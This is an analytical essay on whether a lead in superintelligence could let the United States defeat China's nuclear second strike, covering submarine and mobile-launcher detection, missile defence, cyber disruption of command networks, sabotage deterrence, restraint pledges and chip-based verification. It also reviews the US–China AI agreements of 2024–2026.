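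Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War, when he estimates the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that "mere months" might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

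In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call AI-driven AI research "intelligence recursion". If it made research ten times as fast, a laboratory would achieve a decade of AI progress in one year. They distinguish a "strategic monopoly", in which nothing can check the leader's power, from "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader is superior in everything short of nuclear war. They think AI might expose submarines hidden in the oceans or greatly improve missile defence, but they warn governments against trying to gain a strategic monopoly.

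If AI research ran ten times as fast as before, the current American lead of about seven months would be worth 70 months of progress at the old pace, or just under six years. To match the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, a country seven months ahead would need research to run 34 to 51 times as fast, while a country with a tenfold speed-up would need to be two to three years ahead. These are low estimates, because they assume that weapons development speeds up as much as AI research.

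The evidence so far supports acceleration, but not on that scale. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, found very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project that effect forward. OpenAI's models have made discoveries in mathematics and physics, so AI can do original research. But a new submarine detector needs trials at sea and can't be checked by computer alone, as a proof can.

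If the AI Security Institute's faster February estimate reflects a real change of pace, models' cyber ability began improving about 1.7 times as fast as before. AI's own contribution to research may be part of the reason, but so may extra compute. The estimate predates the strongest models of 2026, so the current pace may be faster.

The argument also assumes that the leading country can control the AI it builds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) identifies this assumption as the main difference between people who expect superintelligence to give one country dominance and those who expect it to end in human extinction.

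### What an attacker would have to destroy

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. If both sides have it, starting a nuclear war is suicidal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, including 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft.

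A country needs only a small part of such an arsenal to protect itself. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the prize. In a crisis over Taiwan, a better economy or drone force would not stop China from accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

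Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to defeat a second strike when she and Sam Winter-Levy spoke to 80,000 Hours in November 2025. An attacker could destroy all the enemy's weapons first (a "splendid first strike"), build missile defences that stop the retaliation, or disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate. It could also combine these methods. Missiles in silos are the easiest weapons to find because they do not move, so submarines and mobile launchers are the main difficulty.

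### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks almost all radar and radio waves, so navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that modern submarines are quiet enough to collide with each other by accident, and that growing ship traffic is making the oceans noisier.

AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and pick out patterns human analysts would miss. Asia Times reports that AI, sensor networks and underwater drones are already making submarines harder to conceal. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also proposes searching for them from space. In some conditions, radar satellites can see the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Laser satellites could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather.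 Neither method could follow a submarine continuously, so Pimpale would use underwater drones for that.

Searching for submarines is expensive because the search area is so large. Suppose one underwater sensor can detect a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away. It covers about 314 square kilometres, so watching 26 million square kilometres of ocean (10 million square miles) would take at least 83,000 sensors. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the detection range. If AI doubled the range, the searcher would need a quarter as many sensors, but if quieter submarines halved it, the searcher would need four times as many.

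China has less room to hide its missile submarines than the United States does. If it kept them in the South China Sea, which covers about 3.5 million square kilometres, roughly 11,000 such sensors could watch the whole area. But the United States would have to install and maintain the sensors in waters that Chinese forces patrol. China could also jam them, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon mentions a suggestion that countries could move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Qinghai in China, where an enemy's submarine hunters could not follow.

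The long service life of submarines gives the side searching for them an advantage, because a navy cannot redesign a hull as quickly as a rival can update software. In a thought experiment, Pruet and colleagues suppose that AI makes undersea sensing research ten times as fast from 2030. Navies would then have a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the 12 planned US Columbia-class submarines had left on its first deployment. Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough, however, in the superconducting materials that could make magnetic detection more practical.

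### Finding mobile launchers

China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on large vehicles. Crews hide these launchers under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and move them at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding them than to finding submarines, because the task is largely to recognise a known object in a very large set of images. China has shown its launchers in public parades, which gives developers pictures for training a model. Radar satellites can also take images through cloud and in darkness.

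An attacker still has to hit a launcher that may have moved since the last sighting. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could travel 20 kilometres during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile, so it could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres. Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. That would reduce the area to about 140 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce it further, but a launcher that drove twice as fast would have four times the area to hide in.

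An attacker would have to succeed like this against every launcher. Suppose a country has *n* hidden launchers and the attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is *pⁿ*, and the average number of survivors is *n*(1 − *p*).

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 50 | Chance that none of 50 survives | Chance that none of 100 survives |
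|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% | 90% |

A first strike with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would very probably end in nuclear retaliation, even though that success rate would be excellent in a conventional air campaign. The defender can lower the attacker's odds of destroying every launcher by building more of them. Decoys also lower those odds, because they draw away sensors and warheads and so reduce *p*, the chance of destroying each launcher.

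### Shooting down what survives

With missile defence, an attacker's first strike could leave a few enemy weapons intact. But one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If the defences had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, two of the 200 would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 13 per cent. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of 300 missiles, a rate that would let through three of 300 nuclear warheads.

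Pimpale argues that cost has been the main obstacle to missile defence, and that AI could remove it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker, even if the interceptor always works. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s by automating engineering and office work. If interceptors cost $100,000 each, defence would cost less than attack.

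Pimpale's own numbers do not quite support that reversal. A tenfold saving would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold saving. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI eliminated all of these costs, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the spending goes to manufacturing, where AI could replace some engineers and make components cheaper, but the companies would still have to buy materials and assemble the product.

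Only a small share of space-based interceptors would be near China when it launched, because in low orbit they circle the Earth about every 90 minutes. If that share were one in 20, a fleet of 30,000 would have 1,500 in position to fire. That might be plenty against a handful of missiles that had survived a first strike, but not against a large arsenal with many decoys.

Countries can also deliver nuclear weapons without ballistic missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, apparently partly in response to American missile defences. Fearon expects that near-perfect defences would push other countries towards similar weapons, manoeuvring missiles or even bombs smuggled in before a war.

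### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker could also stop the launch order from getting through, without first destroying the weapons. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think cyber attack is perhaps the most plausible use of AI against a nuclear force. A command bunker may be 700 metres underground, but its occupants still need networks to reach the weapons. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, though no test has shown that it can break into a working nuclear command system.

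Governments isolate these systems from outside networks and can isolate them further. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes, which a hacker cannot read remotely. He also points out that disruption is usually temporary, so an attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the other side restored contact.

A common command network matters because it breaks the assumption of independence in the launcher calculation. Suppose all 50 launchers depend on one network, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling it for long enough to destroy every launcher. If that fails, the launchers scatter and each has an even chance of surviving. The attacker still destroys each launcher with an overall probability of 95 per cent:

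**0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95**

The average number of surviving launchers is still 2.5, but the chance that none survives rises from about 8 per cent to about 90 per cent, because the launchers mostly survive or are destroyed together.

In the other 10 per cent of cases, about 25 launchers would survive, far more than the attacker would expect from the average. The attacker can have shared weaknesses too. If it used one AI model to find every launcher and a new type of camouflage fooled that model, it would miss many at once. The defender can reduce its own weakness by running several unconnected networks. It could also authorise crews to fire if they lost contact with their leaders, but that would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

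### Factories, tests and warning time

The plans for a disarming strike require a lot of hardware. The 83,000 underwater sensors in the example would take four and a half years to build at 50 a day, and they would then have to be laid. According to Pimpale, the United States does not expect to launch the first satellite of its planned radar constellation until 2028. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow progress, but he expects robots to build more robots until production is no longer a constraint. The first robot factories would still take time to build.

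Large construction projects also give a rival warning. China would see thousands of new satellites and could respond by building more launchers. Pimpale accepts that this would work in the short term. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the outcome depends on whether AI advances faster than threatened countries can adapt. Software that gets more out of data a country already collects would give rivals no such warning. An American breakthrough in analysing satellite images, for example, could make Chinese launchers easier to find, and China might not know that it needed to respond.

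The leading country's inability to test the attack is a more lasting obstacle than construction time. A disarming strike requires thousands of steps to work together on the first attempt, against forces that the enemy has deliberately hidden. AI could run better simulations, but they would rest on guesses about those forces. Fearon doubts that anyone could reliably estimate the odds. By the table's figures, a president told that the chance of success against each launcher was 99 per cent would believe that the chance of complete success was 61 per cent. If the true figure for each launcher was 95 per cent, the real chance of complete success would be 8 per cent.

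The United States could test some parts separately, for example by trying to track its own submarines or following Chinese ones in peacetime. Such tests would build confidence in the sensors but would not show how Chinese forces would behave once a war began.

Leaders may also refuse to attack even if the odds look good. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only nuclear power. Pimpale replies that accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral objection to attacking. But that estimate holds only if the strike succeeds, because a single surviving submarine could kill millions of people in the attacker's cities.

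Together, these obstacles make it very unlikely that a lead of months would let the United States disarm China. Disarmament would be more plausible with a lead of several years and AI that greatly sped up manufacturing, especially if China was slow to respond. Arsenals smaller than China's would be at risk sooner.

### The danger of a partial advantage

An advantage can be dangerous even if it isn't decisive. Suppose better sensors reduced the number of Chinese launchers expected to survive a US first strike from 20 to 2.5. No sensible leader would start a war for that advantage in a calm period. But in a crisis over Taiwan, a president who believed that China was about to fire might strike first, preferring to face two or three missiles rather than 50. China's leaders would know this, which would give them a reason to fire early. Fearon considers this kind of mutual fear in a crisis more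 likely to cause a nuclear war than a planned attack.

An AI advantage can threaten nuclear stability even if it is only perceived. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel compelled to strike first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise argues that both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the nuclear risks countries accept.

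Public claims that AI will bring dominance can do harm even if they are wrong. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that a race driven by expectations of an overwhelming first-mover advantage is itself a serious danger to the United States. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. AI is at most one of several reasons for these upgrades, but fear of it could add to the demand for weapons.

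Specialists disagree about whether a faster race would make this better or worse. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives, so a fast and open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which seems unlikely when each side would want to hide a breakthrough in finding the other's weapons. Pruet and colleagues focus more on whether AI's benefits arrive gradually or suddenly. If they arrive gradually, the trailing country has little reason to attack, but the prospect of a sudden and decisive jump could make preventive sabotage or war look worthwhile.

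### Limits of the comparison with nuclear weapons

People who expect AI to bring dominance often compare it to the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the main differences between the two technologies. AI is a general-purpose technology developed mainly by private companies, and software is much harder to detect than a nuclear plant. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is and how quickly it will improve.

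Nuclear weapons also protect a country that is behind more reliably than AI does. A state with a few dozen nuclear weapons can deter one with thousands, because losing even a few cities is unacceptable. There is no equivalent level of AI capability that is enough to deter a stronger rival. Having the world's second-best model does not by itself deter the owner of the best one, and a model good enough to protect a network this year may be inadequate next year. A country that falls behind in AI therefore has more reason to rely on its nuclear weapons.

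The bomb's makers knew it worked after the first nuclear test in 1945. AI, by contrast, improves through frequent releases, and a government could not tell from any single test whether it or its rival had gained a decisive advantage.

Hatz still finds the comparison useful, because nuclear history provides concepts such as second-strike capability and shows which policies failed. It also shows how hard it is to keep secrets. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, despite its tight security, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A laboratory that hoped to turn a few months' lead into permanent dominance would have to protect its methods better than the Manhattan Project did.

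## How a rival responds

Even if AI cannot disarm China, Chinese leaders may fear that one day it will. A larger American lead makes the United States safer only if that fear does not push China into actions that harm American security more than the lead improves it.

### Why AI sharpens the security dilemma

During the Cold War, American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos, so each government knew roughly how strong the other was. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that AI can't be counted this way and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore disagree about who is ahead and by how much. In September 2026, Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most test-based estimates are nearer seven months, so a Chinese planner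 who believed Trump would think the lead was about twice as large as those estimates suggest.

Secret break-ins make the military balance even harder to judge. A government could enter a crisis without knowing that its rival was already inside its networks, and both sides might then expect to win a war.

Fast progress gives a rival less time to respond calmly. If AI research ran ten times as fast, a year's progress would take about five weeks, and the rival might learn of it only afterwards.

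Civilian and military work also look alike. A company can use the same data centre to serve office workers and to train a model that breaks into networks, and a satellite image won't show which it is doing. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's success at a board game as evidence of American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). Americans have similar fears about China's military-civil fusion.

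### What the side that is behind can do

The most obvious response is to race harder. The United States shows strong signs of doing this, even though it is ahead. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most mental work. Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds much less sign that China is racing to build superintelligence. China has not imposed the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear work, and its leaders do not talk publicly as if they were trying to build it first. Both observations are weak evidence, since a secret programme would look much the same from outside.

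China is visibly racing to do without American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200s they are now allowed to buy because they were trying to build their own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thinks they are probably many years behind. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further American restrictions to push China's companies towards self-sufficiency.

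A rival's second option is to use cheap countermeasures. The PLA already practises against decoys and jamming, and it is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data. China can also withhold gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into chips and military equipment. So far it has held back. On 24 November, eight days after Washington moved to restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, China extended its suspension of curbs on those minerals. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast that rented chips would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, so the provocation was considerable. A researcher at the commerce ministry said China still had "many options".

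A country that fears for its deterrent can also build more nuclear weapons. Suppose better American sensors raised the chance of destroying each Chinese launcher from 90 to 95 per cent. Half as many launchers would survive on average, and China could make up the loss by doubling its force. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, but this build-up was under way before today's AI models appeared.

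A weaker state might also automate its retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system, though this too would make an accidental war more likely.

There is less evidence of sabotage. The best-documented Chinese actions against American AI companies are distillation campaigns, which leave the original model intact. Chinese hackers have broken into American power grids and could use that access against data centres, but their known purpose was wider than attacking AI. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed that such buildings are easy to hit, though Iran was already at war. American export controls serve one aim of sabotage by delaying Chinese projects, but they are legal and don't damage anything.

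The most extreme response to a rival's lead is to start a war before that lead becomes decisive. States have fought preventive wars before, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders would be more tempted to take such a risk if they could see the rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Fear of a rival's lead is most likely to matter in a dispute over Taiwan, because of the island's chip factories.

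China's recent conduct does not look like preparation for an early war over AI. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi also has a domestic reason to want calm, because the Communist Party holds a leadership congress in 2027.

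### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to create stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive. Each government would threaten to disable any rival project that looks like a bid for a decisive strategic advantage, so neither would gain by starting one if both believed the threat.

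A government carrying out the threat would begin with spying and covert interference in a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, to missile strikes. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the US and China are already in this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

Critics object that the red line is unclear. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI companies already use AI to help build more advanced systems as part of their normal work. A rival could claim that they had crossed the line, or fail to notice when they did. To address this, the proposal calls for governments to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones and explain in advance how they would respond. Some vagueness might help, since a cautious government would stop well short of an unclear line. However, a commercial laboratory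 under pressure from competitors might not stop unless its government made it.

The attacker also has to find the project and do lasting damage, which is difficult if the developer has hidden or dispersed its work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their 2025 critique "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to develop better cyber weapons for sabotage. Their case is stronger for the largest training runs, which are hard to hide or disperse, than for a breakthrough in software, which would be much harder to detect.

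The most serious objection is that a strike could escalate, because the target would be on the territory of a nuclear power. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and agreeing on the steps of escalation beforehand. In a later article, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. If that is right, a frightened government might accept a high risk of war, which would make its threat to strike more credible. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks at one extreme of the debate over how likely preventive conflict is, and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette at the other.

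Accidents could also lead to retaliation. Training runs sometimes fail because of faulty chips or software, and a government that expected sabotage might blame its rival for such a failure.

### When sabotage looks worthwhile

A government that is behind will be tempted by sabotage when:

**p × H > C**

Here *p* is the chance, as the government sees it, that its rival will gain a decisive advantage and use it. *H* is the harm this would do, and *C* is the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. That cost has two parts:

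**C = c + r × R**

The first part, *c*, is the direct cost of the operation. The second is the chance of war, *r*, multiplied by the harm of a war, *R*.

Suppose Chinese leaders consider American domination and a major war equally bad, and give each a harm of 100. They believe there is a 10 per cent chance of domination if they do nothing. They also believe sabotage would do them a direct harm of 1 and have a 5 per cent chance of leading to war. The expected harm is 0.10 × 100 = 10 from doing nothing and 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 from sabotage. With these beliefs, they would choose sabotage despite a one-in-20 chance of a catastrophic war.

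| What is actually true | Expected harm that sabotage prevents | Expected cost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the leaders believe | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| The chance of domination is 2%, not 10% | 2 | 6 | No |
| The chance of war is 20%, not 5% | 10 | 21 | No |
| Sabotage has only a 50% chance of working | 5 | 6 | No |

The numbers are invented, but they show how one wrong belief can make a disastrous decision look reasonable. Leaders could also make the opposite mistake and ignore a real danger. If sabotage delayed the American project by only a year, they would face the same choice again, and a second attack would bring their total losses to about 12, more than the harm they hoped to prevent.

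Real leaders have very little evidence for estimating *p*. Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

### Promises of restraint

The leader can try to lower *p* without giving up its technology. Patell and Guest propose that the United States demonstrate restraint, by which they mean convincing rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival fears that outcome only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that Washington would use it. If Chinese leaders put those chances at 50, 40 and 50 per cent, their product is the 10 per cent in the example. Persuading them that the chance of Washington using its advantage is only 25 per cent would halve the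 total to 5 per cent, and sabotage would no longer look worthwhile.

The simplest way for the United States to reassure China is a public pledge of restraint, because a president who breaks one loses credibility. But an aggressive government could make the same pledge, wait until it had overwhelming power and then break it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries might be too weak by then to do so. The next president might also have different goals. Patell and Guest concede that the United States would find it hard to make its restraint credible if everyone were certain that it would soon gain such power. They think this would be easier if China were unsure, because modest reassurance might then be enough.

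Stronger guarantees would make attacking the rival difficult or impossible, rather than just embarrassing. Some depend on technology that does not exist yet.

### Chips that could prove what they are doing

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how AI chips might let one country check another's promises. Each chip would carry a small "guarantee processor", protected by a tamper-resistant case, that reports on or limits what the main chip does. A government could then prove, without handing over its models, that a data centre had kept to an agreed limit.

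China would have good reason to suspect that an American security chip contained a back door, and the United States would suspect the same of a Chinese one. One solution is to put two processors in each device, one from each country, and lock the device if their outputs disagree. This might raise the cost of the security features from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Each country could also build the protective cases for the other's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to make them hard to open.

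Inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished chips to look for tampering. If they tested one chip in 1,000, the chance of catching at least one of *n* altered chips would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 altered chips, about 10 per cent for 100 and 0.1 per cent for a single chip. Sampling would therefore work best against a large secret training run. It would do little to stop someone from smuggling out a finished model, because that might take only one altered chip.

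Governments would also have to track the chips they already own, which lack these features. A limit based on hardware becomes less effective as software improves. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, then in three years a stock of chips too small to matter today could do work that would now take 27 times as many chips.

### What the US–China meetings produced

American and Chinese leaders have made several agreements on AI since 2024, but none includes a way to check compliance.

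| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons | White House statement and Chinese summary |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold talks on AI | Chinese announcement |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Statements by both governments |
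| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People should be involved in major military operations | Bessent's spoken account |

The 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden is narrow, but it covers one clearly defined decision, the use of nuclear weapons. It weighs against a Chinese or American "dead hand", and both leaders gave up little by making it, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. However, neither country can inspect the other's launch procedures.

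Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Bessent would lead the American side. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that at the Washington summit later in September, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and promised another exchange by November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum may be the most useful result, because a quick call could keep one side from mistaking a failed training run or a stray drone for an attack.

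Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the summit, he announced the understanding on human control of military AI. Neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The official Chinese account says Xi asked for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military use. A declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued the same day (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026) promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how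 the understanding would work.

The rule as Bessent described it would change very little. He said that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. An officer who approves a list of targets from Maven already meets that standard, even with only seconds to check each one. A drone that chooses its own target might meet it too, if a general ordered the operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

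The two governments may also want different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that China seemed to use an earlier AI dialogue mainly to stabilise the wider relationship, while American officials treated it as specialised work on security risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will get "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on each side can test models, set thresholds and act on the results. Trump says Xi plans to attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, where the two may meet again (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)).

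### Whether restraint gives away the lead

Trump believes restraint would waste an advantage. After the September summit he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open its technology to its rival. Bessent calls the US lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Aschenbrenner's case for racing is that only a country well ahead can give up part of its lead to work on safety.

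Chinese observers see the American position as one-sided. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, says Washington seems to want shared management of risks while it keeps its technological advantage. China makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. The same article calls three-way arms negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

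The argument that restraint protects a lead rests on American self-interest. A war would harm the United States far more than the ability to threaten China's survival would benefit it. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. It also shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Methods for keeping AI under control could be worth sharing for the same reason, though some might also help China build more useful models.

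Much of this disagreement comes from using "restraint" for policies that require very different sacrifices. If American laboratories stopped work for six months and Chinese ones did not, most of a seven-month lead would disappear. A crisis hotline or a promise not to threaten China's survival would not delay American research. Hardware verification falls between these extremes, because it would take years of engineering and reveal something about where each country keeps its chips. The measures that require the least sacrifice are also the least convincing, and they will be harder to believe if the American lead grows from months to years.
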